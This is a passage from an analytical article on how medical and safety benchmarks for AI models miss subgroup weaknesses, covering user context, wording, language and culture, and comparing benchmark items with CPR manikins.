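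Fifty items are enough to show that this model has a problem, since even 74% is far below 94%, but a milder weakness could go unnoticed. If the model scored 88% on the children's questions, the margin of error would be about 9 points, and the shortfall could easily be due to chance.

Large medical datasets have the same problem. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared two models that predict which intensive-care patients will die in hospital. The test data covered about 50,000 admissions, divided into 158 overlapping subgroups chosen in advance. In nine subgroups, the difference between the models clearly exceeded a minimum set beforehand. Only one subgroup, patients with a heart diagnosis, met the study's statistical criteria and had enough data for a dependable result. Heart patients aged 80 and over ranked as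 the most vulnerable subgroup, but there were too few of them to be sure.

If the invented benchmark had contained no children's questions, the model would have scored 94%. Leaving out a subgroup can therefore make a model look better. Even when a benchmark includes those questions, evaluators need labels to pick them out.

### Subgroups that nobody has labelled

In their 2018 study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Existing face collections contained mostly light-skinned people, so they gathered 1,270 photographs of members of parliament and labelled each one by skin type. The systems' overall accuracy ranged from 88% to 94%, but error rates reached 35% for darker-skinned women and stayed below 1% for lighter-skinned men.

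Two years later, Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described "hidden stratification", in which a category in a medical dataset contains unlabelled subgroups on which a model performs differently. One model seemed good at recognising a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Many of those X-rays showed a chest drain, which treats the condition. The model did much worse on patients without a drain, who still needed a diagnosis.

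In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) searched for such subgroups automatically. They used 223,228 chest X-rays to train and test a model that detects enlarged hearts. A clustering program then sorted the 22,281 test images into 15 groups, using image features and the model's predictions. The researchers compared these groups with ones based on recorded details, such as race or the direction of the X-ray beam.

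| Group of X-rays | Accuracy | Enlarged hearts detected | Other X-rays correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | 87% | 47% | 94% |
| White patients | 87% | 43% | 94% |
| Black patients | 83% | 60% | 89% |
| Beam from back to front | 89% | 59% | 93% |
| Beam from front to back | 87% | 46% | 94% |
| Discovered group A4 (support devices) | 89% | 39% | 96% |
| Discovered group A14 (support devices) | 91% | 15% | 98% |
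| Discovered group A5 | 61% | 98% | 2% |

Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the discovered groups, and from 80% to 94% across the groups based on recorded details. The lowest figure, for group A5, is partly a result of the method. The model called almost all the images in this group enlarged, and a group formed partly from the model's positive answers will contain few correct negative ones. The group shows where the model makes mistakes but does not correspond to any recognisable kind of patient.

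Groups A4 and A14 both contain many patients with support devices such as tubes, yet the model detected 39% of enlarged hearts in A4 and only 15% in A14. Nothing in the records explained the difference. The model's accuracy in A14 was still above average, because few of those patients had an enlarged heart and answering no was usually right. An evaluator who compared only accuracy across groups would have mistaken A14 for one of the model's strengths.

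Labels are often missing. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States, in which fewer than 4% of the devices came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% with results by age.

### The same case in different words

A model's performance may also depend on the wording of a case. Most medical question benchmarks use tidy, exam-style descriptions, whereas patients write in many ways. Researchers test the effect of wording with perturbations, which are controlled changes to a question that should leave the right answer the same.

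*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with ten physicians. The study started from 1,954 cases, including posts from a medical forum on Reddit, summaries of cancer patients and exam-style descriptions of skin conditions. Each case required three yes-or-no decisions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see someone in person, and whether they needed a test or referral.

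The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite the cases. Some versions swapped the patient's gender or removed all mention of it. Others made the language more emotional or colloquial, or added anxious and uncertain phrases. The originals and rewrites totalled 6,232 scenarios. Three physicians judged each scenario in a smaller set of 2,454, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The physicians' majority advice on the original version counted as the right answer, so accuracy here means agreement with doctors rather than patient outcomes.

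On the original cases, GPT-4o scored 91.7%, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%. With colourful language it lost 10.1 percentage points, and Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model, lost 15.9. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, never lost more than 3.6 points, but it started with the lowest accuracy. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians, and rewording often increased this tendency.

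The 10.1-point drop may overstate the effect of tone. The researchers changed the tone of only the Reddit posts and cancer summaries, but the original average also included the exam-style cases. If GPT-4o already did worse on Reddit posts in their original wording, part of the drop comes from leaving out the exam-style cases.

#### Cases on which physicians' advice did not change

Rewriting can also change the medical content by accident. A patient who describes pain more dramatically may seem to be in more pain, and a doctor might reasonably respond differently. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority advice was the same before and after the rewrite. They also recalculated the original accuracy on those cases, so that both accuracies came from the same set. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points,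 averaged over all four kinds of rewrite.

| | Overall | Manage at home | See someone in person | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

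One of DeepSeek's figures is probably a misprint, because the three decisions average −10.9 but the published overall figure is −14.2. A figure of −10.7 for managing at home would bring the average to −14.2.

All five models still lost accuracy, so accidental changes to the medical content are unlikely to explain the whole effect. But the check can't show that physicians are more consistent than models, because the researchers kept only the cases on which the physicians had been consistent. Selecting cases on which GPT-4o gave the same advice twice would have favoured GPT-4o in the same way. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that two versions can lead to the same yes-or-no answer without being medically equivalent.

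#### Noise, contradiction and demographic labels

In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 240 cases. The models performed similarly on clean descriptions, where five of the seven correctly identified the most urgent problem in 39 out of 40 cases. The models' results differed much more when the researchers added irrelevant detail or emotional language, or had the patient contradict the medical findings.

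In one case, blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol, but the patient firmly denied drinking and GPT-5 dropped the correct diagnosis. Across the contradiction cases, GPT-5 reversed nine of the about 33 answers it had first got right (27%), while DeepSeek reversed two (6%). With so few answers, the margin of error on GPT-5's figure is about 15 percentage points. A patient's denial also adds new information as well as changing the wording, although it should not outweigh clear test results.

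Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, put a sentence giving the patient's age, sex and race in front of 150 exam questions and compared six models' answers with and without it. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). Some of these changes may reflect confusion caused by the extra sentence, because the program gave the patient's age as 45 whenever a question did not begin with the patient's age. It could put a 45-year-old in front of a question about a newborn, and it introduced a patient into a question about a study's statistics.

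Gourabathina and colleagues used more natural rewrites of gender and tone, which physicians also judged. Shen and colleagues used newer models but fewer cases of each kind. In all three studies, a model's accuracy on one wording was a poor guide to how consistently it would answer other wordings, but the studies' percentages measure different things, so they can't be ranked.

Changing the wording can also improve one aspect of an answer and worsen another. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) rewrote patients' own questions as neutral medical descriptions. The models then gave shorter lists of possible diagnoses, more of which were plausible, but they left out more of the likely diagnoses and more of the dangerous ones. Whether the neutral wording helped depends on whether the reader cares more about having a short list or about not missing something serious, and a single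 accuracy score would have to favour one of these.

### Bias and random variation

A model that changes a fifth of its answers when someone adds a demographic label is unstable, but it is biased only if the changes favour or harm a particular group. Language models also vary their answers even when the question is unchanged, so researchers need to know how often this happens before attributing a difference to the label.

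Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models descriptions of patients in pain, changing only the patient's race and sex. Some versions stated these outright, and others implied them through a name. Some models could run with different settings, so the researchers tested 24 configurations in all. They made 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient, enough for chance alone to produce about 70 apparent differences at the usual significance threshold. After they corrected for this, no differences remained.

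Their results rule out large differences in how severe the models judged the pain to be. They are less conclusive about strong painkillers, because one of the two experiments could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points between patients. The commercial models, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also relatively small.

The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race or sex. The white male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. A hospital could find no bias in either of two models and still treat its patients very differently depending on which one it bought.

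The absence of detectable racial bias in pain ratings does not extend to homelessness or to decisions about mental health assessments. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) summarises a study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models' recommendations differed by race, housing, income and LGBTQIA+ identity in ways that had no medical justification.

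### Whether stronger models close the gaps

Many of these results concern old models. Gourabathina and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and several others of a similar age. In *PatientAgentBench*, Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, though Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones.

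The researchers, who work at Amazon, had ten models each hold 1,200 conversations with simulated patients. The models could look up records, book appointments and request prescriptions. Two language models marked each conversation from 1 to 5 on six aspects of care, and the pass mark was 3.

Stronger models did much better at assessing how urgently patients needed care, with pass rates ranging from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest. These rates measure how often the assessment was adequate, but they don't compare groups of patients. Differences between groups were small for every model, with overall scores varying by at most 0.11 points with age and 0.14 points with gender identity.

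Nine of the ten models received their lowest helpfulness score with transgender patients, though the difference was small. All ten were given the same scenarios, which makes the consistency across models weaker evidence than it appears. If the scenarios with transgender patients happened to be harder, every model would tend to do worse on them. Presenting the same scenario with only the gender identity changed, as Young and Matthews did with race and sex, would show whether gender identity itself affected the scores.

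The patient's manner affected scores more than age or gender identity did. Models assessed urgency less well when patients were terse, stoic or sceptical, and GPT-5.5's scores varied by 0.79 points across personalities, more than any other model's. More capable models still had this weakness, and the gap in performance between clinical and purely administrative requests was wider among the strongest models. They asked good questions when a patient reported symptoms, but often processed a change of pharmacy without checking on a patient whose record was concerning.

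The two models that did the marking, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also came first and second in the test. The researchers hid the models' names from the markers, but language models may still give higher scores to answers in their own style. Clinicians scored a sample of the conversations, and their scores were within one point of the markers' scores 79% to 93% of the time. This agreement is better evidence for the large differences between strong and weak models than for a difference of a tenth of a point between groups of patients.

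### Why rankings can stay the same

A benchmark may rank models correctly even when its scores are misleading for some patients. In *Rethinking Patient Education as Multi-turn Multi-modal Interaction*, Yao, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to explain X-rays and other scans to simulated patients. They ranked the models within each of 20 disease groups and compared each ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.925, where 1 means an identical order, and the lowest was 0.871.

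For 13 models, the rank correlation is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared changes in rank) / (13 × (13² − 1))

A correlation of 0.925 corresponds to a sum of squared rank changes of about 27, or 2.1 per model. The typical model therefore moved by about one and a half places, the square root of 2.1. The order was stable, but neighbouring models could still swap places.

Models keep the same ranking when a harder subgroup lowers all their scores by a similar amount. If three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on one disease and 70%, 60% and 50% on another, their order is the same for both, but patients with the second disease get much worse answers from all three. Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern. Models averaged 2.56 out of 5 with angry patients and 3.24 with anxious ones, but the rankings for each patient type had an average correlation of 0.884 with the overall ranking.

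A hospital can rely on a stable ranking to choose between models, but it needs the scores for angry patients to decide whether any model is good enough for them. Similarly, the men averaged deeper compressions than the women on every manikin spring, but that did not show which group reached the minimum depth.

The rankings were also stable partly because of the choice of models. Yao and colleagues tested models ranging from very small ones to GPT-5.1, and a strong model will usually beat a very weak one whatever the disease. Average scores differed by 1.23 points between models but by only 0.27 between diseases. Rankings of models that are close in ability would probably be less stable. Many of the disease groups were also small. Among diseases with at least five cases, the five hardest had only six to eight cases each.

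The order did change in an example from Shen and colleagues. Their index measures how completely and concisely a model extracts the medical facts from a description, and higher scores are better.

| | Plain description | Emotional description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.53 | 3.98 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.40 | 6.14 |
| DeepSeek | 4.38 | 5.46 |

GPT-5 led by a wide margin on plain descriptions but came last of the three models on emotional ones. A test that used only plain descriptions could therefore mislead someone choosing a model to read patients' own messages. The researchers created the index themselves, and it combines several qualities, so part of the reversal could come from longer or less focused answers rather than missed facts.

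### How the choice of cases changes a comparison with doctors

The mix of cases also affects comparisons between AI and people. In October 2026, Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Physicians worked through the same kind of simulated case. The figures below are from Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

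| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

The system's accuracy was almost the same on both sets, while the physicians did better on the more typical cases. Its lead therefore depends on how many hard cases a benchmark includes:

lead = 33 + 14 × share of very hard cases

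If the two sets were mixed equally, the system would lead the physicians by 40 points. It would lead in any mixture, because it did better on both sets. But neither set represents an ordinary family doctor's patients, many of whom have common complaints that a doctor recognises easily, so the formula can't predict the lead in such a practice.

The physicians on the hard cases were generalists who could consult reference materials, according to *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a report on the study by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Specialists, who would normally handle such patients, did not take part. The 36% is therefore a fair measure of generalists working alone, but a hospital that refers its hardest cases to specialists would probably have a higher baseline.

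Both sets were also simulations. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the results do not establish what would happen to patients, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study. Such a study would cover whoever arrives, including patients who describe their symptoms badly, but its results would still depend on which hospital Microsoft chooses.

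## Safety tests that assume a generic user

A capability question usually has a right answer, so an evaluator can mark it without knowing who asked. A safety evaluator has to judge whether a reply could do harm, and the same reply can harm one reader and help another.

### How a safety benchmark produces a score

A typical safety benchmark has a fixed list of prompts, a judge that labels each reply safe or unsafe, and a rate calculated from the labels. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a large example from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. The official test has 12,000 English prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm, weapons of mass destruction and advice on health or money.

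The model under test gives one reply to each prompt. Several other language models judge the reply against written rules, and people check a small share of the verdicts. The score is the share of replies that break the rules.

MLCommons gives a model one of five grades, mostly by comparing the percentage of its replies that break the rules with a reference score from small, openly available models. For example, a model that breaks the rules in 120 of 12,000 replies scores 1%. If the reference score is 0.8%, the ratio is 1.25, which earns the middle grade, "Good". The grade therefore shows how a model compares with others, not how much harm its replies would do.

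Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, 89% used fixed data and 68% tested single exchanges instead of conversations. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between degrees of harm.

### Where the generic user comes in

A prompt about losing weight usually omits the writer's age, health and income, so neither the model nor the judge scoring its reply has these details. AILuminate does include two types of user, "naive" users who ask directly for something hazardous and "knowledgeable" users who add a misleading justification. Both groups include malicious and vulnerable people, and the benchmark does not report separate results for each group. Its forerunner, described in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), separated typical, malicious and vulnerable users, and many models' rates of unsafe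 replies differed strongly between the three.

AILuminate's judging rules also assume a generic reader. They allow medical, legal or financial advice if the reply includes a disclaimer anywhere, and the judge does not check whether the advice is accurate. Judges can apply this rule consistently, but a suggestion to consult a professional helps only readers who notice it and can afford to follow it.

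Some developers separately test how their models respond to vulnerable users. Anthropic reported that its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed much like earlier ones on safety overall, but that some replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm had got worse. It largely dealt with the problems by changing the standing instructions the models receive in its chat service.

### One reply, several readers

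In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how a safety rating changes when the judge knows who is asking. They collected 2,700 Reddit posts about health and money, and had a language model turn those that sought advice into general questions. They kept 48 questions, none containing personal details, with six on each of eight themes, including debt, home buying, dieting and drinking.

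People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Each profile covered 14 facts, such as income, debts, health and family. Highly vulnerable clients faced several risks at once, like illness, isolation and little money. The researchers kept three profiles for each vulnerability level and theme.

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing any profile. OpenAI's o3 rated the replies from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for the people in the profiles. The ratings were based on how likely harm was, how severe it would be and how well the reply guarded against it.

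| Topic and model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |

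For highly vulnerable users, ratings fell by about two points, from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). The three models ranked in the same order in every column, although some of the differences between them are tiny. A test without profiles would therefore have ranked them correctly but missed the danger to the people most at risk.

Here the models' replies stayed the same and only the consequences for the reader changed, whereas in the experiments with manikin springs the students' compressions changed with the chest. Adding more questions would not reveal the danger unless the judge also knew who was asking.

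One question was how to lose weight without gyms or expensive diet plans. The reply recommended eating less, moving more and keeping track of weight. The judge rated it 5 for a generic user. But the user profile described a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia, for whom tracking weight could trigger a relapse. The reply advised people with a history of disordered eating to see a professional, but only at the end. Under AILuminate's disclaimer rule, it would not have mattered where this advice appeared.

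A second example is less convincing. A gig worker with $3,500 of credit card debt asked what to do with a small inheritance, and the reply suggested putting it in savings while he decided. Kempermann and colleagues object that he would earn roughly 4% on the savings while paying over 20% on the card. But the same reply also recommended paying off high-interest debt, so he would lose money mainly if he left the inheritance in savings. At those rates, delay would cost him about $47 a month.

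#### How much of the drop comes from the judge

The judge's instructions may have caused part of the drop. Under them, the judge could subtract a point for highly vulnerable users and add a point for users with low vulnerability. If it always subtracted the point, that would account for about half of the drop, leaving 0.8 to 1.2 points. The added point could explain the entire rise for users with low vulnerability, which was always less than a point.

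Kempermann and colleagues did not validate the ratings against expert human judgement. They regard the similar pattern across models and topics as preliminary evidence that the judge is reliable, but the same judge produced all the ratings, so any bias would affect all of them. They describe the study as exploratory, and three profiles per level cannot represent all vulnerable people. The study gives good reason to think that a user's circumstances can change a safety verdict, but it gives only a rough estimate of the size of the effect.

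### When users describe themselves

Real users often mention something about themselves, which could help a model give safer advice. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from a profile to each question and collected new replies. For each theme, ten professionals ranked the facts by their importance for safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one.

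The professionals' and users' top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts for health themes and 3.75 for finance, so users said they would mention most of what professionals wanted to know, though people may reveal less in practice. Professionals did not always agree with each other. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, they scored 0.84 for debt but only 0.15 for substance use and other risky habits.

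When the question included five facts about the user, ratings for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4. The gap between ratings with and without the full profile shrank from almost 2 points to between 0.7 and 0.9 in finance, and from about 2 to between 1.3 and 1.4 in health. Disclosure removed about half of the gap or more in finance, though Kempermann and colleagues call its effect minimal.

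Better replies may not explain all of this improvement. The judge without a profile could also read the facts added to the question, which would bring its ratings closer to those of the judge with a profile. On the other hand, the published gaps appear to be absolute differences, so random variation in the judge's ratings would keep them above zero even if the profile made no difference.

### Models that answer without asking

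Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, tested whether eight models that handle both images and text ask for information they lack. They built 5,181 scenarios from 584 real photographs. Each scenario included a question and a user profile that only the judge could see. For example, a model might see a photograph of baklava without knowing that the user has a nut allergy.

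The models answered without asking for more information in 86% to 99% of cases. Without the profile, no model averaged more than 2.6 out of 5 for safety in any subject area, and all did substantially better with it.

To make the test difficult, the researchers chose profiles of users for whom ordinary advice would be risky, so the scores do not show how often a typical user is in danger. One of the five qualities they scored was how well the reply suited the user, which is hard to achieve without knowing anything about the user. A reply that scored 3 on each of the other four qualities and 1 on this one would average (4 × 3 + 1) / 5 = 2.6.

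Asking questions before every reply would also be tiresome. Sun and colleagues built a program that predicts when a request needs more context, and it performed well on their benchmark. *HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice on privacy, safety and security, found potentially problematic or harmful advice in one in ten replies, often because models had overlooked context. The test does not establish when a model should ask first rather than answer in full.

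Some risks appear only over time. Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Her*, followed 102 adults who chatted with role-playing AI companions for a week and then stopped for a week. People who began with problems such as depression or loneliness felt some relief while using the companions, but some had worse depressive symptoms after stopping. Because everyone used a companion, the study cannot show whether the companions caused the worsening. Even so, a benchmark of single replies could not have detected that change.

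### Languages and cultures

Many safety tests also assume that the user writes in English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small test of Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024. The model gave no unsafe replies to 75 harmful requests in English. When researchers machine-translated the same requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, 35 of its 375 replies (9.3%) were unsafe. Each language produced only five to eight unsafe replies, too few to rank the languages. A small language model classified the replies as safe or unsafe.

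Models can also give less harmful replies in a language other than English. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,235 security-related tasks in English and Korean, and the Korean versions generally drew less harmful replies. For tasks that mentioned particular places or institutions, the researchers also replaced American details with Korean ones, which partly cancelled the effect of the language in some models. A translated American scenario is therefore a poor substitute for a Korean one. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that refusal rates depended on whether a prompt stated the user's background or implied it through dialect.

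A high rate of safe replies in another language may only mean that the model is bad at that language. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of African languages, separates replies that handle a risk properly from those that are harmless only because they are incoherent or off topic. It also reports that, in an early experiment, up to 70% of the judges' assessments of unsafe prompts in African languages failed or were blocked.

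Human annotators can catch such errors. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint test of ten languages in which government AI safety institutes used them to check an AI judge. But local annotators do not necessarily decide what to test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that Kenya's institute annotated the Kiswahili replies but did not choose the models or define the measures. Claims to cover many languages also need checking one language at a time. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), an audit of 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, found that such claims often did not hold for the individual language.

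Culture can matter even when the language stays the same. MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether to buy a clock as a retirement present for a Chinese colleague. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds like a phrase about attending to someone's funeral, so a good reply would warn the user. MLCommons is developing a benchmark in which regional partners write the prompts and decide what counts as a suitable reply.

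### Harms that do not depend on who asks

Some replies, such as instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, are dangerous whoever receives them. A judge can recognise the danger without knowing details such as the user's income or health, so fixed prompts suit these harms better than they suit personal advice. Kempermann and colleagues accept this, and propose tests of user welfare in addition to tests for universal harms.

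A model may respond differently to different people even when the harm does not depend on who they are. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) ran the same 176 tasks with and without a short description of the user. With the description, models generally completed less of the harmful tasks and refused more often, though the effects were modest and not always statistically reliable. These results suggest that evaluators should vary the user description in the prompt even when the same standard of harm applies to every reply.

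### The cost of knowing the user

Tailoring replies to users can require sensitive information. The profiles Sun and colleagues used include disability, emotional state and history of substance use, which many people would not want a company to store.

Disclosure can also make a model less useful. On harmless tasks in Yildirim's study, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59.5% with no description of the user, 50.7% with an ordinary one and 44.6% when the description also mentioned a mental health condition. More information about the user does not always make a model safer, either. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that personal background can lead a model to mistake a harmful request for a legitimate one.

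These objections apply more to services than to tests. Evaluators can use imaginary people, as Kempermann and colleagues did, or public statistics. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark for American teenagers' mental health, using survey data to estimate how common each problem is. Developers can also act on the results without collecting personal data. For example, putting the warning first would have made the weight-loss reply safer for any reader with an eating disorder.

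But giving the judge a user profile may not be enough. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 AI judges and found that they seldom changed a verdict when the context conflicted with their assumptions about safety. The judge in Kempermann and colleagues' study did change its ratings, but it was instructed to analyse the user's vulnerabilities first.

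### Which safety claims are affected

The generic-user criticism matters most for claims about advice, because the person who acts on it usually bears the risk.

| Claim about a model | What evaluators need to vary |
|---|---|
| It breaks the rules less often than another model on these prompts | Nothing |
| It refuses to help anyone build a weapon | The language, wording and description of the user |
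| Its health or financial advice is safe | The profile that the judge sees |
| It is a safe companion for lonely people | The user, over weeks of conversation |
| It is safe to use in Kenya | The language, local situations and local standards |

AILuminate's overall grade combines several of these claims. MLCommons also grades each hazard separately, but a top grade for advice means only that the model almost always added a disclaimer or gave no advice.

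## Where the comparison fails: benchmark items can be varied and sampled

Benchmarks stay the same because evaluators choose to reuse their items. An evaluator who suspects that a model's answers depend on the user's language or circumstances can edit the questions and run the test again. Manikins stay the same mainly because they are expensive to change, and a training centre that wants a different body usually has to buy or build one.

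### Changing a manikin

Wofford and colleagues' survey of simulation centres puts the price of a full-body manikin at $19,000 to $25,000. *A Realistic, Low-Cost Simulated Automated Chest Compression Device* gives a wider range of $1,800 to $50,000, and *Application of 3D Printing in Training Health Care Providers* (Micallef, Broekhuyse and colleagues, 2022) quotes $65,000 to $85,000 for Laerdal's SimMan.

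Altering an existing manikin costs much less. An instructor can change the chest's stiffness by swapping the spring, as Thurlow and colleagues did between sessions. Stiffness can make a large difference to beginners' scores. In *The impact of cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) manikin chest stiffness on motivation*, a randomised trial, the median compression score was 29 for children who used a soft manikin and 8 for those who used a standard one.

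Covers can change the shape of a manikin's chest. Royal Papworth Hospital (2026) has begun putting breast vests, which came from courses in breast examination, over its CPR manikins so that learners can practise placing their hands and defibrillator pads. Laerdal, which makes the manikins, also sells a bralette. *5 Things That Happen When You Train with the CPR Bralette* lists benefits that instructors notice, such as more questions about whether to remove the bralette, but gives no measurements.

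Micallef and colleagues made new faces for a Canadian hospital's SimMan manikins. They scanned two volunteers, one East Indian and one Jamaican, printed moulds and cast silicone overlays. The materials for both overlays cost 235.65 Canadian dollars, while a single commercial overlay cost about 1,200. More than half of the total went on one-time purchases such as pigments and paints, so the materials for a third face would cost about 50 dollars. These figures exclude the scanner, the printer and the team's time, and each mould took about two days to print. The overlays also got in the way of inserting a breathing tube, and the 18 students who tried them rated how well they could do it at only 2.29 out of 5.

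Some alterations are less convincing. Centres told Wofford and colleagues that they used wigs and interchangeable genitalia to turn male manikins into female ones, but one complained that even convertible manikins looked "overwhelmingly masculine".

Instructors can already vary a full-body simulator's symptoms cheaply, because software controls them. The SimMan in *Improving emergency management of status epilepticus*, a trial of how doctors treat prolonged seizures, could convulse, foam at the mouth and change its breathing and pupils, and its vital signs responded to treatment. An instructor could give it a seizure in the morning and a different illness in the afternoon, but would need new parts to give it a larger body. The cost of varying a test subject therefore depends more on whether the change is to software or hardware than on whether the test is in AI or medicine.

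Hiring people can also be cheaper than buying manikins. *Manikins versus simulated patients in emergency medicine training* calculates that simulated patients, at €15 an hour, cost €810 per course, or €4,050 for the five courses held each semester. Using manikins instead would have required four at about €10,500 each, and upkeep alone would have cost €5,200 a semester. A school can hire a different person each time, but students can't practise chest compressions on them.

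### Changing an item

Language models can now write test items from documents and check one another's work. *OKBench* (2025) turns the previous day's news into multiple-choice questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) creates tasks from book chapters, and *FinInteract* (2026) creates ambiguous questions from financial filings.

| Source material | Items | Cost of using the models | Cost per item |
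|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 2,350 | $4.21 | 0.2 cents |
| Book chapters | 1,854 | $515 | 28 cents |
| Financial filings | 173 | about $54 | 31 cents |

The price of a $19,000 manikin would pay for about 61,000 benchmark items at 31 cents each. But the 31 cents excludes human labour, and in the financial benchmark people checked 10–20% of the accepted items. If a specialist earning $120 an hour spent five minutes on every item, the cost would rise to about $10 each. The same money would then pay for about 1,800 items, which is still far more variety than one manikin offers.

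Cheap items can also reproduce an established test's ranking of models. *YourBench* (2025) recreated seven parts of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects, for under $15. The models ranked in the same order on the new questions as on the originals. This is good evidence for using such questions to rank models, but two tests can produce the same ranking and still give different scores.

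### Templates and paired changes

A template is a question with slots for names, objects or numbers. *LPDS* (2026) describes symbolic templates, which also record the logical structure of the problem, so that a program can fill the slots and work out each new answer. For example:

A shop has {boxes} boxes of {size} pencils and sells {sold}. How many are left?

answer = boxes × size − sold

Suppose an item asks how many pencils are left from 3 boxes of 12 after 10 are sold. The answer is 26. Changing the numbers creates a new item with a new answer, while a perturbation changes something else and leaves the answer at 26. The kinds of perturbation below come from *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition on mathematical reasoning, and the examples are invented.

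| Perturbation | Example |
|---|---|
| Rephrase | "A shop sells 10 pencils from its 3 boxes of 12. How many remain?" |
| Rename | The shop becomes "Ana's shop" |
| Change the domain | Boxes of pencils become trays of eggs |
| Distract | "The shop also has 5 pens" |
| Add typos | "How mnay are left?" |

Giving the same model both versions makes the comparison more precise, because both versions test the same problem. Suppose a model answers 170 of 200 questions correctly. After a rewording, it gets 20 of those wrong but corrects 8 of its earlier mistakes, so its score falls from 85% to 79%. The margin of error for the change is:

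margin = 1.96 × √(lost + gained − (lost − gained)² / n) / n

With 20 answers lost, 8 gained and n = 200, the margin is about 5 points, so the drop of 6 points is just large enough to distinguish from chance. With two unrelated sets of 200 questions, the margin would be about 7.5 points, and the same drop could easily be luck.

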